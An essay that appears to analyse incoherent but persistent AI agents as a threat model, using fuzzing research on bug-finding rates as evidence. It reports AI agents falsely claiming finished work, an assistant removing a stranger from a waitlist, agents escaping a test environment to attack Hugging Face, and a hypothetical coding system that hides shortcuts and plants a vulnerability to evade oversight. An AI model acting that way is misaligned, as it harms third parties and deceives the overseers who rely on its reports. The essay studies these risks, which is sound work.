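# Incoherent but tenacious agents as a neglected threat model

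## The question and the ideas it rests on

A threat model is an account of who or what could cause harm, by what route and under what conditions. "A burglar comes in at night through the unlocked window" is a threat model for a house. The best-known threat model for advanced artificial intelligence centres on a planner, a system that has one unintended goal, works out how to reach it, and rarely makes a mistake. A less familiar one centres on a searcher, which does harm because it keeps trying, even though nearly all its attempts fail and, taken together, they may not serve any particular goal. The question is how much of the danger from AI could come from a searcher alone.

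If each of a searcher's n attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A searcher that fails 999 times in 1,000 therefore needs about 2,300 attempts to match a planner that has one attempt and a 90% chance of success. Whether 2,300 is a lot depends on the time and effort each attempt takes, which can be very little for software that runs in many copies at once. The formula assumes that something recognises the success when it comes and that failures don't end the search.

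### The terms

An agent is an AI model that acts in many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. For example, an assistant is acting as an agent when it opens a gym's booking page, fills in the form, reads the error message and tries again. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, adds that an agent acts "to pursue goals with little to no human oversight". That addition is harmless for most purposes, but here it would assume an answer to part of the question, because it is unclear how far an agent's actions amount to pursuing goals.

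A coherent agent consistently pursues one stable set of goals. The stock example is an AI that overthrows governments to make more paperclips after the owner of a paperclip company tells it to maximise production. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, pointed out that this scenario requires both intelligence and "supercoherence", meaning behaviour more coherent than that of any human or human institution.

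Incoherence means actions or errors that serve no single goal. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of AI agents, describes an agent named Ash that posted "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but replied again whenever someone new addressed it.

There is also a narrower, statistical measure, which comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They run a model many times on the same tasks and split its error into two parts:

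Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. Their "error-incoherence" is the total variance across a set of questions divided by the total error, which gives a number between 0 and 1. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time scores 0. If a model answers a four-option question correctly 70% of the time and spreads its other answers evenly over the three wrong options, its bias² is 0.12 and its variance is 0.48 on the squared-error version of the measure, so it scores 0.8. The measure needs a known right answer. It describes how errors scatter but doesn't show whether a model has a stable goal, because a model that pursues a fixed goal unreliably could also score high.

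Tenacity, or persistence, means continuing to try after failure, within one run or across many. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic revealed that its model Claude had made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematical problem after 650 failed ideas. The person overseeing the work contributed mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". *AGI Milestone*, by the software entrepreneur Ruohang Feng, stresses that people can now buy persistence in the form of computing power, copy it and run it in parallel, none of which they can do with human stubbornness.

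A searcher also needs a checker, which is whatever indicates that an attempt has succeeded. Software testers call this an oracle. A crash or a passed test can serve as one. Eryk Salvaggio's *Models Don't Go Rogue* (Cybernetic Forests) describes a checker that developers build into the training of current models. They pose questions whose answers they can verify, and reward the text that leads to those answers. With a good checker, a searcher can succeed without understanding why its attempt worked.

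A planner schemes when it pretends to be aligned (to be acting as humans intend), or hides misbehaviour, as part of a plan to gain power or reach a hidden goal. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) applies the word to AIs that game their training specifically to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives an example in which developers reward a coding system for each of its changes that goes live. The system takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once it has gained trust and wider permissions, it plants a vulnerability that lets it publish code without oversight.

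### Skill without a stable goal

Incoherence is different from incompetence. A chess beginner who wants to win every game can be perfectly coherent and still lose them all. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* were closer to being competent but incoherent. They could carry out various complex tasks, but they frequently reported finishing work they had not finished, and in one case two of them validated each other's flawed reasoning.

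Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the entity applies coherently. If total capability doubles from 10 units to 20 while the coherent fraction falls from 50% to 40%, effective capability still rises from 5 to 8. A system can therefore become less coherent and more effective at the same time, so evidence that models are growing less coherent would not by itself be reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein lists this as one way the essay's fairly optimistic conclusion could mislead.

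Some apparent incoherence may be incompetence. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a reply to *The Hot Mess of AI*, separates decaying attention and a failure to seek out needed information from failures in a model's values. It predicts that the first two account for most cases, but this has not yet been measured. Whether the prediction is right affects the remedy, because attention and information-seeking are engineering problems, although the reply also expresses doubt that engineering fixes will keep working as systems grow.

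A more awkward difficulty with the definitions is that persisting towards an outcome already takes a little coherence. Axios reports that an Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waitlist for a fitness class. The assistant discovered that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. The assistant was tenacious, but it also served a single goal, its user's, quite steadily, so the case is weak evidence that incoherent agents do harm. In other searches, the steadiness comes from outside the searcher. A simple loop keeps launching new attempts and the same checker tests them all, however muddled each attempt is.

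It therefore makes more sense to ask how much coherence a given harm requires, and where it is required, than to sort agents into coherent and incoherent ones. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* takes a similar position. It argues, through a thought experiment, that a random person given great power would probably pursue subgoals that are useful for almost any end, despite being inconsistent. On this view, the familiar arguments about dangerous subgoals require only "somewhat coherent" agents, not supercoherent ones.

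### Three strengths of one thesis

The claim that danger does not need a coherent agent can mean three things, which call for very different amounts of evidence:

(a) Some serious harm needs no coherent agent.

(b) Such harm makes up a large share of the total risk from AI.

(c) Even permanent loss of human control could come about this way.

One well-documented case would be enough to establish (a), but not (b) or (c). Because (b) is a claim about proportions, defending it also requires estimating the harm that coherent agents might do and weighting every outcome by its severity, so that a thousand small accidents could count for less than one unlikely catastrophe. Defending (c) requires showing how disorganised search could defeat people who have noticed it and are trying to stop it, and then keep them defeated.

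People who take incoherence seriously accept different claims from this list. Sohl-Dickstein thinks incoherent AI can do harm and is the more likely kind of misalignment in practice, but he compares the harm to industrial accidents and misinformation, and thinks existential risk comes only from AI that narrowly pursues a wrong goal. He in effect accepts (a) and rejects (c). In the blog post that accompanies their paper, Hägele and colleagues also compare the harm to industrial accidents, giving the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

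Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) leave (c) open in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They describe a future "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", and they expect malfunctions to occur occasionally even if researchers solve alignment. Their argument is theoretical, and they decline to assign probabilities to particular scenarios.

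Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes the plainest case against (b), finding it "relatively implausible" that a mistake by itself could lead to severe harm. It argues that where adversaries are a concern, the protections defenders already build against deliberate attack should also stop accidents, and that elsewhere ordinary safety engineering greatly reduces the danger. It allows for two exceptions, military uses and research that unknowingly produces a harmful technology, and then treats mistakes as out of scope for the rest of the paper.

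This is a reasonable argument about mistakes as the document defines them. But the definition covers only relatively short sequences of outputs whose harmful consequences the system did not know about, and the argument depends on how rarely "a small number of non-adversarial actions" could do severe damage. A tenacious searcher takes a very large number of actions, and some of them will look just like an attack. Some of its behavior would count as misalignment, which the document defines broadly enough to include harm produced by flawed rewards. The threat model is neglected in the sense that the document has no separate category for the combination of incoherence and persistence, though the work of Stix and colleagues shows that it has not been entirely overlooked.

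### A scale of outcomes

"Harm" covers too much ground for these claims to be testable without some gradation. Four levels will do.

| Outcome | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| One breach | Damage to a single system or account, which its owner can contain | An agent reads one firm's private files |
| Costly multi-system incident | Damage across several systems or organisations, with an expensive recovery | An intrusion spreads through a company's servers and on to its customers |
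| Mass harm | Death, injury or severe loss for a great many people | Electricity fails across a region in midwinter |
| Permanent loss of control | People can no longer stop or correct AI systems and cannot regain the ability | No shutdown or repair remains possible |

Stix and colleagues grade loss-of-control events in a similar way, by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). "Deviation" covers events below the economic threshold that the US government uses to identify national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can contain, but only with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. The two axes are useful because the last step, from bounded to strict, is mostly an increase in persistence, and a society can recover from a terrible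 accident if its cause stops.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) covers the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident belongs on the second level. Whether the agents were incoherent is a separate and disputed question.

### Why fuzzing, and why it might mislead

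Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of random or malformed inputs to see which ones make it fail. It is a useful comparison because it separates persistence and checking from planning and understanding, though all four tend to occur together in an AI agent. The simplest fuzzers have no plan and almost no understanding of the program they test, and nearly every input they produce is worthless. They rely on a great deal of machine time and a check for failure, usually a crash. They still find serious faults in real software, and researchers have measured how many attempts that takes and where the method stops working. Fuzzing is therefore evidence against the view that dangerous results require understanding, but it is not evidence about what AI agents will do with the faults they find.

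The main objection is that acting in the world differs from testing software. A tester can restart the program after every failed input, so failure has almost no consequences, and a crash is easy to see. Outside the laboratory, failed attempts leave traces, alert defenders and change the situation for the next attempt, while success may be hard to recognise. Hägele and colleagues similarly observe that combining many attempts to cancel out a model's errors is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it typically cannot restore the world to its earlier state. Irreversibility makes the search harder, but it also means that nobody can undo the one attempt that does damage.

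A small extension of the earlier arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and gets the searcher shut down with probability d, and otherwise the search goes on. A searcher that never gives up then has a p / (p + d) chance of succeeding before it is shut down. If p is 1 in 1,000 and d is 1 in 100, that chance is about 9%. If d is only 1 in 10,000, it is about 91%, but a searcher that gives up after ten attempts would still succeed only about 1% of the time. Tenacity therefore raises the chance of success, but only up to a limit set by the ratio of p to d.

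The objection is also stronger towards the top of the scale. One breach may need only a single success, but permanent loss of control would presumably need a long series of them against people who are fighting back. If it took ten successes in a row, a searcher that never gives up would achieve them about 39% of the time against the inattentive defenders, and about four times in a hundred billion against the watchful ones. Neither figure is a forecast, because real defenders adapt between attempts, and shutting down one copy of a searcher does not stop it if thousands are running.

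## What random testing has found in real software

Those calculations assumed a value for p, the chance of success per attempt, but software testers have been measuring something close to it since 1988. On a stormy night that autumn, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was using his office's Unix system from home over a telephone line. Noise on the line kept adding stray characters to what he typed. He expected the noise but was surprised that it crashed programs, including text editors and word processors. He made the puzzle an optional project in his graduate course. According to the university's *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter Miller co-wrote, three teams attempted it and one succeeded.

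Random testing was in use before it was called fuzzing. In *Fuzz Testing and Fuzz History*, Weinberg (2017) recalls programmers in the 1950s testing their work on punch cards from the trash. The Wisconsin team's contribution was to test with random input systematically, count the failures and trace their causes. Not everyone was impressed at first, and one early reviewer suggested that Miller consider leaving computer science.

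### The first count

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, fed random characters to 88 utilities, small programs that come with Unix for jobs such as editing, sorting and formatting text. (The work is usually dated 1990, when a journal published it.) The inputs were 1,000 to 100,000 characters long, and some included unprintable characters or the zero byte. A script ran each program and then checked for the file that Unix leaves after a crash. A program failed if it crashed or hung (looped indefinitely). Anything else counted as a pass, including nonsense output.

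Between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs failed on each of the six systems the team tested in full. The lowest rate was on IBM's AIX, a commercially tested product, where 12 of 49 programs failed.

Most of the errors were elementary. The largest group involved arrays and pointers, with programs reading or writing beyond the memory they had set aside. The sorting tool tsort, for example, reserved 50 characters for a word but accepted words of any length, so longer words overwrote neighbouring memory. Some programs used an input function that cannot limit how much it reads. The Internet worm of 1988, a self-copying program that crippled much of the early internet, spread partly through the same function. Other programs ignored the warning values that system calls return when something goes wrong. The debugger adb read to the end of each line without checking whether the file had ended, so it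 looped forever if the file stopped mid-line.

In nearly all these cases, a programmer had assumed something about the input. A tester who knows what sensible input looks like will tend to make the same assumption, so generating input at random, without that knowledge, may have been a small advantage here. AIX is some evidence for this, since commercial testing had left so many of these errors in it.

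People had also been running into faults like these for years. When Miller and colleagues informally surveyed the Unix users in their department, all but one of those who replied had met bugs they never reported, and about two-thirds of these bugs were serious. Several explained that it was quicker to work around a fault than to report it. A random generator has no other work to do, so it has no reason to avoid the faults it finds.

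Random testing found a weakness in the command shell csh that people could trigger much more reliably once they understood it. The shell inserted the user's own text into an error message, then passed the message to a printing function that treats percent signs as formatting instructions. A random string containing such an instruction crashed the shell on one system. After the team saw why, they wrote a second string by hand that made most versions of the shell print blank spaces more or less forever. This failure was the only one in the study that automatic testing did not produce.

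### Thirty years of repeats

Miller has repeated the exercise with new students several times, always counting crashes and hangs.

| Study | Programs tested | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Command-line utilities, six Unix systems | 25–33% per system |
| 1995 | Command-line utilities, seven commercial Unix systems | 15–43% per system |
| 1995 | Command-line utilities, Linux and GNU (free software) | 9% and 6% |
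| 1995 | Graphical programs on Unix, valid input only | 26% |
| 2000 | Graphical programs on Windows NT and Windows 2000, valid input only | 45% and 64% |
| 2006 | Command-line utilities on macOS | 7% (10 of 135) |
| 2006 | Graphical programs on macOS, valid input only | 73% (22 of 30) |
| 2020 | Command-line utilities on Linux | 12% (9 of 74) |
| 2020 | Command-line utilities on macOS | 16% (12 of 76) |
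| 2020 | Command-line utilities on FreeBSD | 19% (15 of 78) |

"Valid input" here means random key presses and mouse clicks that a real user could have produced.

The three systems tested in both of the first two studies had improved by 1995. But in *Fuzz Revisited*, Miller, Koski and colleagues (1995) found about 40% of the bugs from 1990 still in the code in exactly the same form, even though the team had published the faulty lines and people had downloaded the tools and bug lists more than 2,000 times.

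The 1995 study also contains the most encouraging result in the series. Random data crashed none of the network services on the three systems where the team tried it. These programs listen for connections from other computers, so they are the ones a stranger can reach. Miller and colleagues credited the attention that companies had given these programs. Another possible reason is that random bytes rarely get past a program's first checks. In the same study's tests of graphical programs, completely random messages mostly tested the code that handles incoming messages, and the testers found more bugs as they made the messages more valid. Both explanations could be true, and the study's results can't separate them.

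In 2006, Miller, Cooksey and Moore generated just 24 files of random characters to test 135 command-line tools, and 10 of the tools crashed (*An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing*). For badly written programs, then, p was far higher than one in a thousand. The graphical programs did far worse. Twenty crashed and two more hung, and the browser Firefox was among those that failed. The failure rate for graphical programs rose from 26% in 1995 to 73% in 2006, but each study tested a different operating system, so the systems could explain the rise just as well as a decline in the quality of graphical software could.

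By 2020 fuzzing was standard practice, and Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, hoped to find that the old failures had become rare. They concluded that things had not improved. The failure rate was 12% on Linux, up from 9% in 1995, and 16% on macOS, up from 7% in 2006.

The comparison is a little unfair to the newer software. The largest inputs in the earlier studies were about 100,000 characters long, whereas the 2020 study used inputs of up to about 100 million. Three of the nine Linux failures occurred only with the larger inputs, and without those three failures the rate would be about 8%, roughly the same as in 1995. The definition of a hang was also broad enough to include a calculator program that finished after six hours.

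Still, no improvement in 25 years is a poor result for tests this simple. Some of the bugs had been in programs that ship with the operating system since 1994, while others were only a year or so old. Array and pointer errors were still common. Safer programming languages should prevent many of those. Of 14 utilities that volunteers had rewritten in Rust, one such language, none crashed, but three hung.

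### How coverage feedback changed the method

Most programs check their input before processing it, and purely random bytes usually fail the check, so the code that runs after it goes untested. A tester can get around this by writing a generator that produces mostly valid input, as the Wisconsin teams did for graphical programs, but this requires knowledge of the format and a new generator for each format.

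Coverage-guided fuzzing gets past the check without that knowledge. "Coverage" means the parts of a program's code that have run. The fuzzer first adds small markers to the program so that it can record them, and then works in a loop:

1. Pick an input from a pool of samples, known as seeds.
2. Change it at random to make a new input.
3. Run the program on the new input and record which code runs.
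4. If the program crashes or hangs, save the input for a human to examine.
5. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the pool. Otherwise discard it.
6. Go back to step 1.

*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) classes this as "grey-box" fuzzing. It falls between black-box fuzzing, which observes only a program's inputs and outputs, and white-box fuzzing, which analyses the program's logic. Grey-box fuzzers use rougher information so that they can run faster. The best-known example is american fuzzy lop, or AFL, which Zalewski announced on a security mailing list in *(kind of) new tool* (2014). According to *Technical Details*, part of the documentation for AFL's successor, AFL++, a new find joins the pool without automatically replacing old ones. The search can therefore follow several incompatible lines at once instead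 of only the best so far.

Step 5 greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. Suppose a program accepts a file only if its first ten bytes are exactly right. Each byte has 256 possible values, so blind guessing takes about 256¹⁰ attempts on average, or roughly a trillion trillion. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time and runs a little new code after each correct one, a fuzzer can keep each input that reaches new code and vary only the next byte. It then needs about 256 attempts per byte, or 2,560 altogether. Real fuzzers need more because they also waste attempts changing bytes that were already right. Still, a searcher that saves its progress after each success can quite easily reach ten successes, which would be very unlikely if every failure sent it back to the beginning.

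In *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014), Zalewski used AFL to test a program that decodes JPEG images. His only seed was a text file containing the word "hello", which the decoder immediately rejected. Within about a millisecond, AFL had tried a version whose first byte happened to match the first byte of a JPEG. The decoder rejected this too, with the same kind of error message, but it ran slightly different code on the way, so AFL kept the input. A change to the second byte soon completed the opening marker of a JPEG file, and the decoder instead reported that the file ended prematurely.

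From there AFL assembled more of the format's internal structures over several hundred generations of inputs and several hundred million runs. After about six hours on an eight-core computer, at roughly ten thousand attempts a second, it produced its first valid image, a blank grey strip 3 pixels wide and 784 tall. AFL then used the strip as a seed and quickly produced many different pictures. Zalewski had not adapted the tool to images or to this decoder, and said he was surprised that it worked.

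Gutmann (2016) was similarly surprised when he tested his own security software with AFL. AFL started from a key file in one format and produced one in a completely different format. The new file was valid in form, but its content was meaningless.

AFL had no plan for making a picture. The structure came from the decoder's checks, which together fully describe a valid JPEG, and coverage feedback let AFL extract that description piece by piece. The method stalls when the environment doesn't reveal partial progress. Zalewski's example is a program that compares its input with a long password in a single operation. A guess with one wrong character runs the same code as complete gibberish, so there is no partial success to save. He expected AFL to be much less successful at inventing PNG images, or web pages of any complexity, from a seed like "hello".

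### OSS-Fuzz and a million sessions

The largest public record of this kind of search comes from OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google launched in 2016 to fuzz open-source software continuously. As of May 2025, the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page.

OSS-Fuzz is still in use now that AI models also search code for flaws. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) is Google's announcement that an AI agent will write patches for some of the bugs OSS-Fuzz finds. It argues that scanners built purely on AI agents often raise many false alarms and cost too much for most projects to run continuously, whereas OSS-Fuzz's false-positive rate is close to zero. Google has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because a fuzzer's report comes with an input that made the program fail.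 The fuzzer has no judgement about what a bug looks like, but it hardly needs any because its checker is so good.

*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 OSS-Fuzz projects. A typical session runs for around ten minutes a day by default. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects, and the second found one in 20%. The rate fell below 5% by the 26th session, then settled at a median of 2.19% and declined only slightly over thousands of sessions. For a project with one session a day, 2.19% is about eight sessions a year that find a bug.

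The early peak is what one would expect from a backlog of old bugs that nobody had looked for in this way. Persistence explains only part of the long tail. A good part of it comes from new bugs, because these projects keep changing. Earlier research that Shirai and colleagues cite traced 77% of fuzzing bugs to recent changes in the code. Their own data fit this, since coverage rose in 52% of the sessions that found a bug, against 21% of those that found nothing. Coverage also fell more often in the successful sessions (28% against 18%), probably because developers had just added a lot of code that the fuzzer had not yet reached. On a program that never changed, each further bug would be harder to find.

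### From a failure to harm

A count of crashes can miss dangerous flaws and include flaws that aren't dangerous. The University of Wisconsin-Madison chapter points out that a compiler that printed the Gettysburg Address in Latin would pass a classic fuzz test as long as it didn't crash. Many crashes are also of no use to an attacker, who generally has to get an input to a machine running the faulty program and make the program do something more useful than stop. The Wisconsin teams did not try to exploit the failures they counted, and Shirai and colleagues treat all bugs alike, whatever their severity.

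Some people complained that the bugs Miller's teams found did not matter because no real user would type such input. By 2006, Miller and colleagues could reply that attackers liked these kinds of bugs best. That is a fair reason to take the counts seriously, but it doesn't establish what fraction of the failures could be exploited.

A flaw that OSS-Fuzz found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, illustrates the gap. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the flaw had probably been there for two decades. It let a program write outside its allotted memory, which can cause a crash or let an attacker run code remotely, though its official severity score was only 4.3 out of 10. Earlier fuzzing had missed it, and Google thought the existing human-written fuzz targets, short pieces of code that each feed a fuzzer's inputs to one part of a program, could never have found it. OSS-Fuzz found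 it after Google had language models write new targets, so here too something with more understanding had to direct the blind search.

Nearly all of this record comes from people who wanted to repair the software. Of the 72,660 OSS-Fuzz reports that Shirai and colleagues collected, 56,173 had the status "fixed", and the service keeps reports private for 90 days or until the bug is fixed. Manès and colleagues note that attackers also use fuzzing routinely, but attackers don't publish how many bugs they find.

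Random input occasionally did damage without an exploit. During the Wisconsin tests, the system monitors top and htop, which can terminate other programs, sometimes killed the fuzzing tools or the tester's own login session. The teams learned early to leave out the shutdown utility, which does nothing with an ordinary user's permissions but turns off the whole machine with an administrator's.

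## When random search beats systematic search, and what it costs

A random fuzzer may find more bugs than a tester who studies the program first, even though the fuzzer wastes almost all its inputs and the tester could make each one check something new. Studying a program takes time, which the fuzzer can use to try more inputs.

In a talk for It Will Never Work in Theory, an event on software research, the computer scientist Marcel Böhme illustrated the trade-off with a small program that reads four characters and crashes if they spell "bad!". It checks the characters one by one, so there are five paths through it. A white-box fuzzer, which analyses the code, can try one path at a time and needs about three inputs on average to cause the crash. A black-box fuzzer, which picks all four characters at random, needs about four billion. Böhme's computer could generate that many in 6.3 seconds,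 so the white-box fuzzer is slower if it spends more than about two seconds on each input. A fuzzer with coverage feedback needs about 10,000 inputs, which took 150 microseconds. The white-box fuzzer would have to spend less than 50 microseconds on each input to be faster than that.

### How much analysis is worth paying for

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, analysed the general case. They sort all of a program's possible inputs into groups, so that the inputs in a group either all reveal the same error or all reveal none. Their idealised systematic tester tries exactly one input from each group, in random order, taking c units of time per input, including analysis. Their random tester draws from all possible inputs with equal probability, taking one unit of time per input. It repeatedly samples the large groups and may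 never reach the small ones.

Böhme and Paul compare how long the two testers take to reach a "degree of confidence" x, which means that the groups they have tried contain at least a share x of all inputs. On average the random tester gets there first whenever

c > 1 / (e·x·(1 − x))

where e is about 2.718 and x is at least 63%. For 90% confidence, x(1 − x) is 0.09, so the limit is 1 / 0.245, or about 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test that takes more than 41 milliseconds is too slow. The limit rises to about 37 times the cost of a random test for 99% confidence, and to about 3,700 times for 99.99%.

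A random tester slows down as it goes because more and more of its inputs land in groups it has already tried, while a systematic tester covers new groups at a constant rate. In one of Böhme and Paul's examples, there are 100 groups of equal size, and a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one. After 80 units of time, the random tester has covered 55% of the inputs and the systematic tester 40%. Both reach 80% after 160 units, and the systematic tester is ahead from then on. Böhme and Paul therefore propose a hybrid that starts at random and switches to the systematic method once that is expected to make more discoveries per unit of time.

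The bound overstates the value of c at which random testing catches up with systematic testing. With groups of equal size, the two methods break even at 90% confidence when c is about 2.6, well below the bound of 4.1. In Böhme and Paul's simulations, the break-even value of c at 99% confidence never exceeded 7, against a bound of 37. Real systematic tools also fall short of the ideal one, because nobody can know the true groups in advance. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) cites a 24-hour contest on the same set of programs in which AFL found 68 bugs and angr, which analyzes the paths through a program, found 16.

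However, "confidence" here counts inputs and takes no account of how much each one matters. A flaw that one input in a trillion triggers has almost no effect on x, so a random tester can reach 99.99% without coming near it. An attacker may need only that one flaw. Böhme and Paul have a second result for testers who want to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time n. The systematic method can find more only if

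c < (n / k) / (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

where k is the number of groups and q is the share of all inputs in the smallest group that reveals an error. A smaller q makes the right-hand side larger, so the systematic tester can afford more analysis. They apply the same formula to paths through a program with a million of them, the rarest of which one random input in 100 million would take. With an hour available and 10 milliseconds per random test, the systematic method is the better choice only if its tests take less than about a second each, which is 100 times as long.

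Their simulations show that random testing can do badly when the groups differ greatly in size. In one set, where most groups each contained less than a millionth of the inputs, the random tester found fewer than 3 of 20 errors in 10,000 attempts. The systematic tester could take up to 100 times as long on each input and still match the random tester. Understanding a program therefore helps most when few inputs trigger the flaw.

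### What one more bug costs

A random searcher might try to make up for its lack of understanding with more computing power. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, examined how much this helps. They ran two coverage-guided fuzzers, AFL and Google's LibFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs, using over four years of processor time. They simulated larger budgets by rescaling the records of these runs, treating six hours on one machine as about 42 seconds on 512 machines. This assumes that the machines share every discovery immediately.

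Finding the same bugs twice as fast took twice as many machines. LibFuzzer needed almost six hours on one machine to make 166 test runs crash, and 512 machines would need less than a minute. This result follows almost directly from the way Böhme and Falk rescaled time. The more interesting finding is that, in a fixed time, each doubling of the machines added only about as many new bugs as the one before. To keep finding new bugs at a steady rate, a searcher has to keep multiplying its resources.

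A simple example shows why the number of inputs needed grows exponentially with the number of bugs found. Suppose one random input in 10 triggers a program's first bug, one in 100 triggers its second, one in 1,000 its third, and so on without end. If a random input triggers a given bug with probability p, then n inputs find that bug with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The average number of different bugs that n inputs find is the sum of these probabilities over all the bugs.

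| Inputs | Bugs found, on average | Chance of finding the 1-in-1,000 bug | Chance of finding the 1-in-1,000,000 bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | over 99.9% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 4.7 | practically 100% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.7 | practically 100% | 63% |

The searcher finds about one more bug with every tenfold increase in the budget. At any budget, it is almost certain to find the easy bugs and miss the hard ones, and only one or two in between are in doubt.

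This depends on some bugs being much harder to find than others. If the program instead had six bugs that were each triggered by one input in 1,000, then 1,000 inputs would find 3.8 of them on average and 10,000 would find practically all six. Böhme and Falk say that their law fails when all the bugs are equally likely to be found, or when only one is left. Their evidence for a wide spread in difficulty is that the measured curves look much like the ones they got by simulating such a spread.

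Because LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, the bug counts show how difficulty varies between programs but provide little evidence about the second and third bugs in the same program. The coverage data provide that evidence, and they mostly follow the same pattern or a worse one. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more of the code in 45 minutes than 8 did. Coverage of the XML library libxml2 turned upward unexpectedly, so Böhme and Falk extended those runs to three months. They found two phases, and in each the computing needed for further coverage grew exponentially at its own steady rate. A rare input may have opened up a part of the library that the fuzzer had not been able to reach, though they do not establish the cause.

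Repeating a known success takes few attempts by comparison. About 3,000 inputs give a 95% chance of hitting the 1-in-1,000 bug again, and a searcher that saved the successful input needs only one. It can also use that input on every other machine that runs the same faulty software, so one lucky find can make a very long search worthwhile if many targets share the flaw.

A searcher that keeps working on the same program also needs exponentially more inputs to find each new bug. In the example, 10,000 inputs find 3.7 bugs on average in one program, but about 174 when spread over 100 different programs with the same pattern of bugs, at 100 inputs each. One practitioner quoted by Böhme and Falk concluded that "fuzzing everything a little" must be lucrative. An agent whose search is full of errors keeps finding easy bugs if it will accept any victim, but if it must get into a particular well-tested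 system, it soon needs far more inputs for each new bug.

Defenders benefit from that steepness if they search first and fix what they find. Suppose the owner of the example program tests it with 1,000 inputs and fixes every bug found. An attacker who then tries 1,000 inputs will find about a third of a new bug on average, and would need about 9,000 inputs to expect one. Böhme and Falk make the same point with a thought experiment about Google, which was then fuzzing its software and many open-source projects on 25,000 machines. If Google found five new critical bugs by using a hundred times as many machines, an attacker who increased the number another hundredfold, to 250 million, would find at most five more.

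Adding machines may also help less than these figures suggest. Most of the benefit of scale for coverage-guided fuzzers came from sharing partial progress. When Böhme and Falk ran 32 of them in parallel without a shared pool of inputs, the fuzzers gained little more from the extra machines than 32 black-box fuzzers did.

However, another practitioner, Cornelius Aschermann, pointed out that better feedback and better ways of changing inputs can reduce the computing power needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. For instance, a fuzzer given the grammar of a file format covers more code with a fraction of the computing power. In the example, making every bug ten times easier to trigger would help as much as using ten times as many machines.

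### What a long run without a find shows

A fuzzer on the steep part of the curve may run for weeks without finding a bug, which is some evidence that the program is safe. If every input has the same independent chance of triggering a bug, then n inputs in a row without a bug give 95% confidence that this chance is below about 3/n. For a million inputs, that limit is about 3 in a million.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, developed a more informative estimate by borrowing from ecology. Biologists who sample insects in a rainforest never catch every species, but they can estimate how much they have missed from the number of species they have caught only once. If there are many of these, there are probably many more that nobody has caught at all. In Böhme's model a test input is a specimen, and the behaviour it produces, such as the path it takes through the code, is its species. Böhme (2018), in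 *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives the basic formula:

Chance that the next input shows new behaviour ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of behaviours that have appeared exactly once in n inputs. If a million inputs have produced 50 such behaviours, the estimate is 1 in 20,000. Triggering an undiscovered bug would count as new behaviour, so the chance that the next input triggers one should be no higher than this. Testers call that chance the residual risk.

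Even when the residual risk of each input exposing a bug is low, a fuzzer can find one within a day. Böhme gives the example of a client who demands an upper bound of 1 in 100 million on that risk. If the true risk were that high, a fuzzer running 10,000 inputs a second would, on average, find a bug in less than three hours.

A long-standing objection to any estimate of this kind is that a program can behave perfectly on one input and fail on a nearly identical one, whereas a bridge behaves much the same under slightly different loads, so an engineer can test it at a few critical ones. Böhme replies that the statistics do not assume smooth behaviour, and that programs built to defeat them, with one branch of vanishingly small probability, are not typical. He tested some of the estimators on six security-critical programs, with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, and they did reasonably well.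 That is a decent answer for ordinary bugs, but it is less reassuring about a flaw that a single strange input triggers, because an attacker has every reason to look for such flaws.

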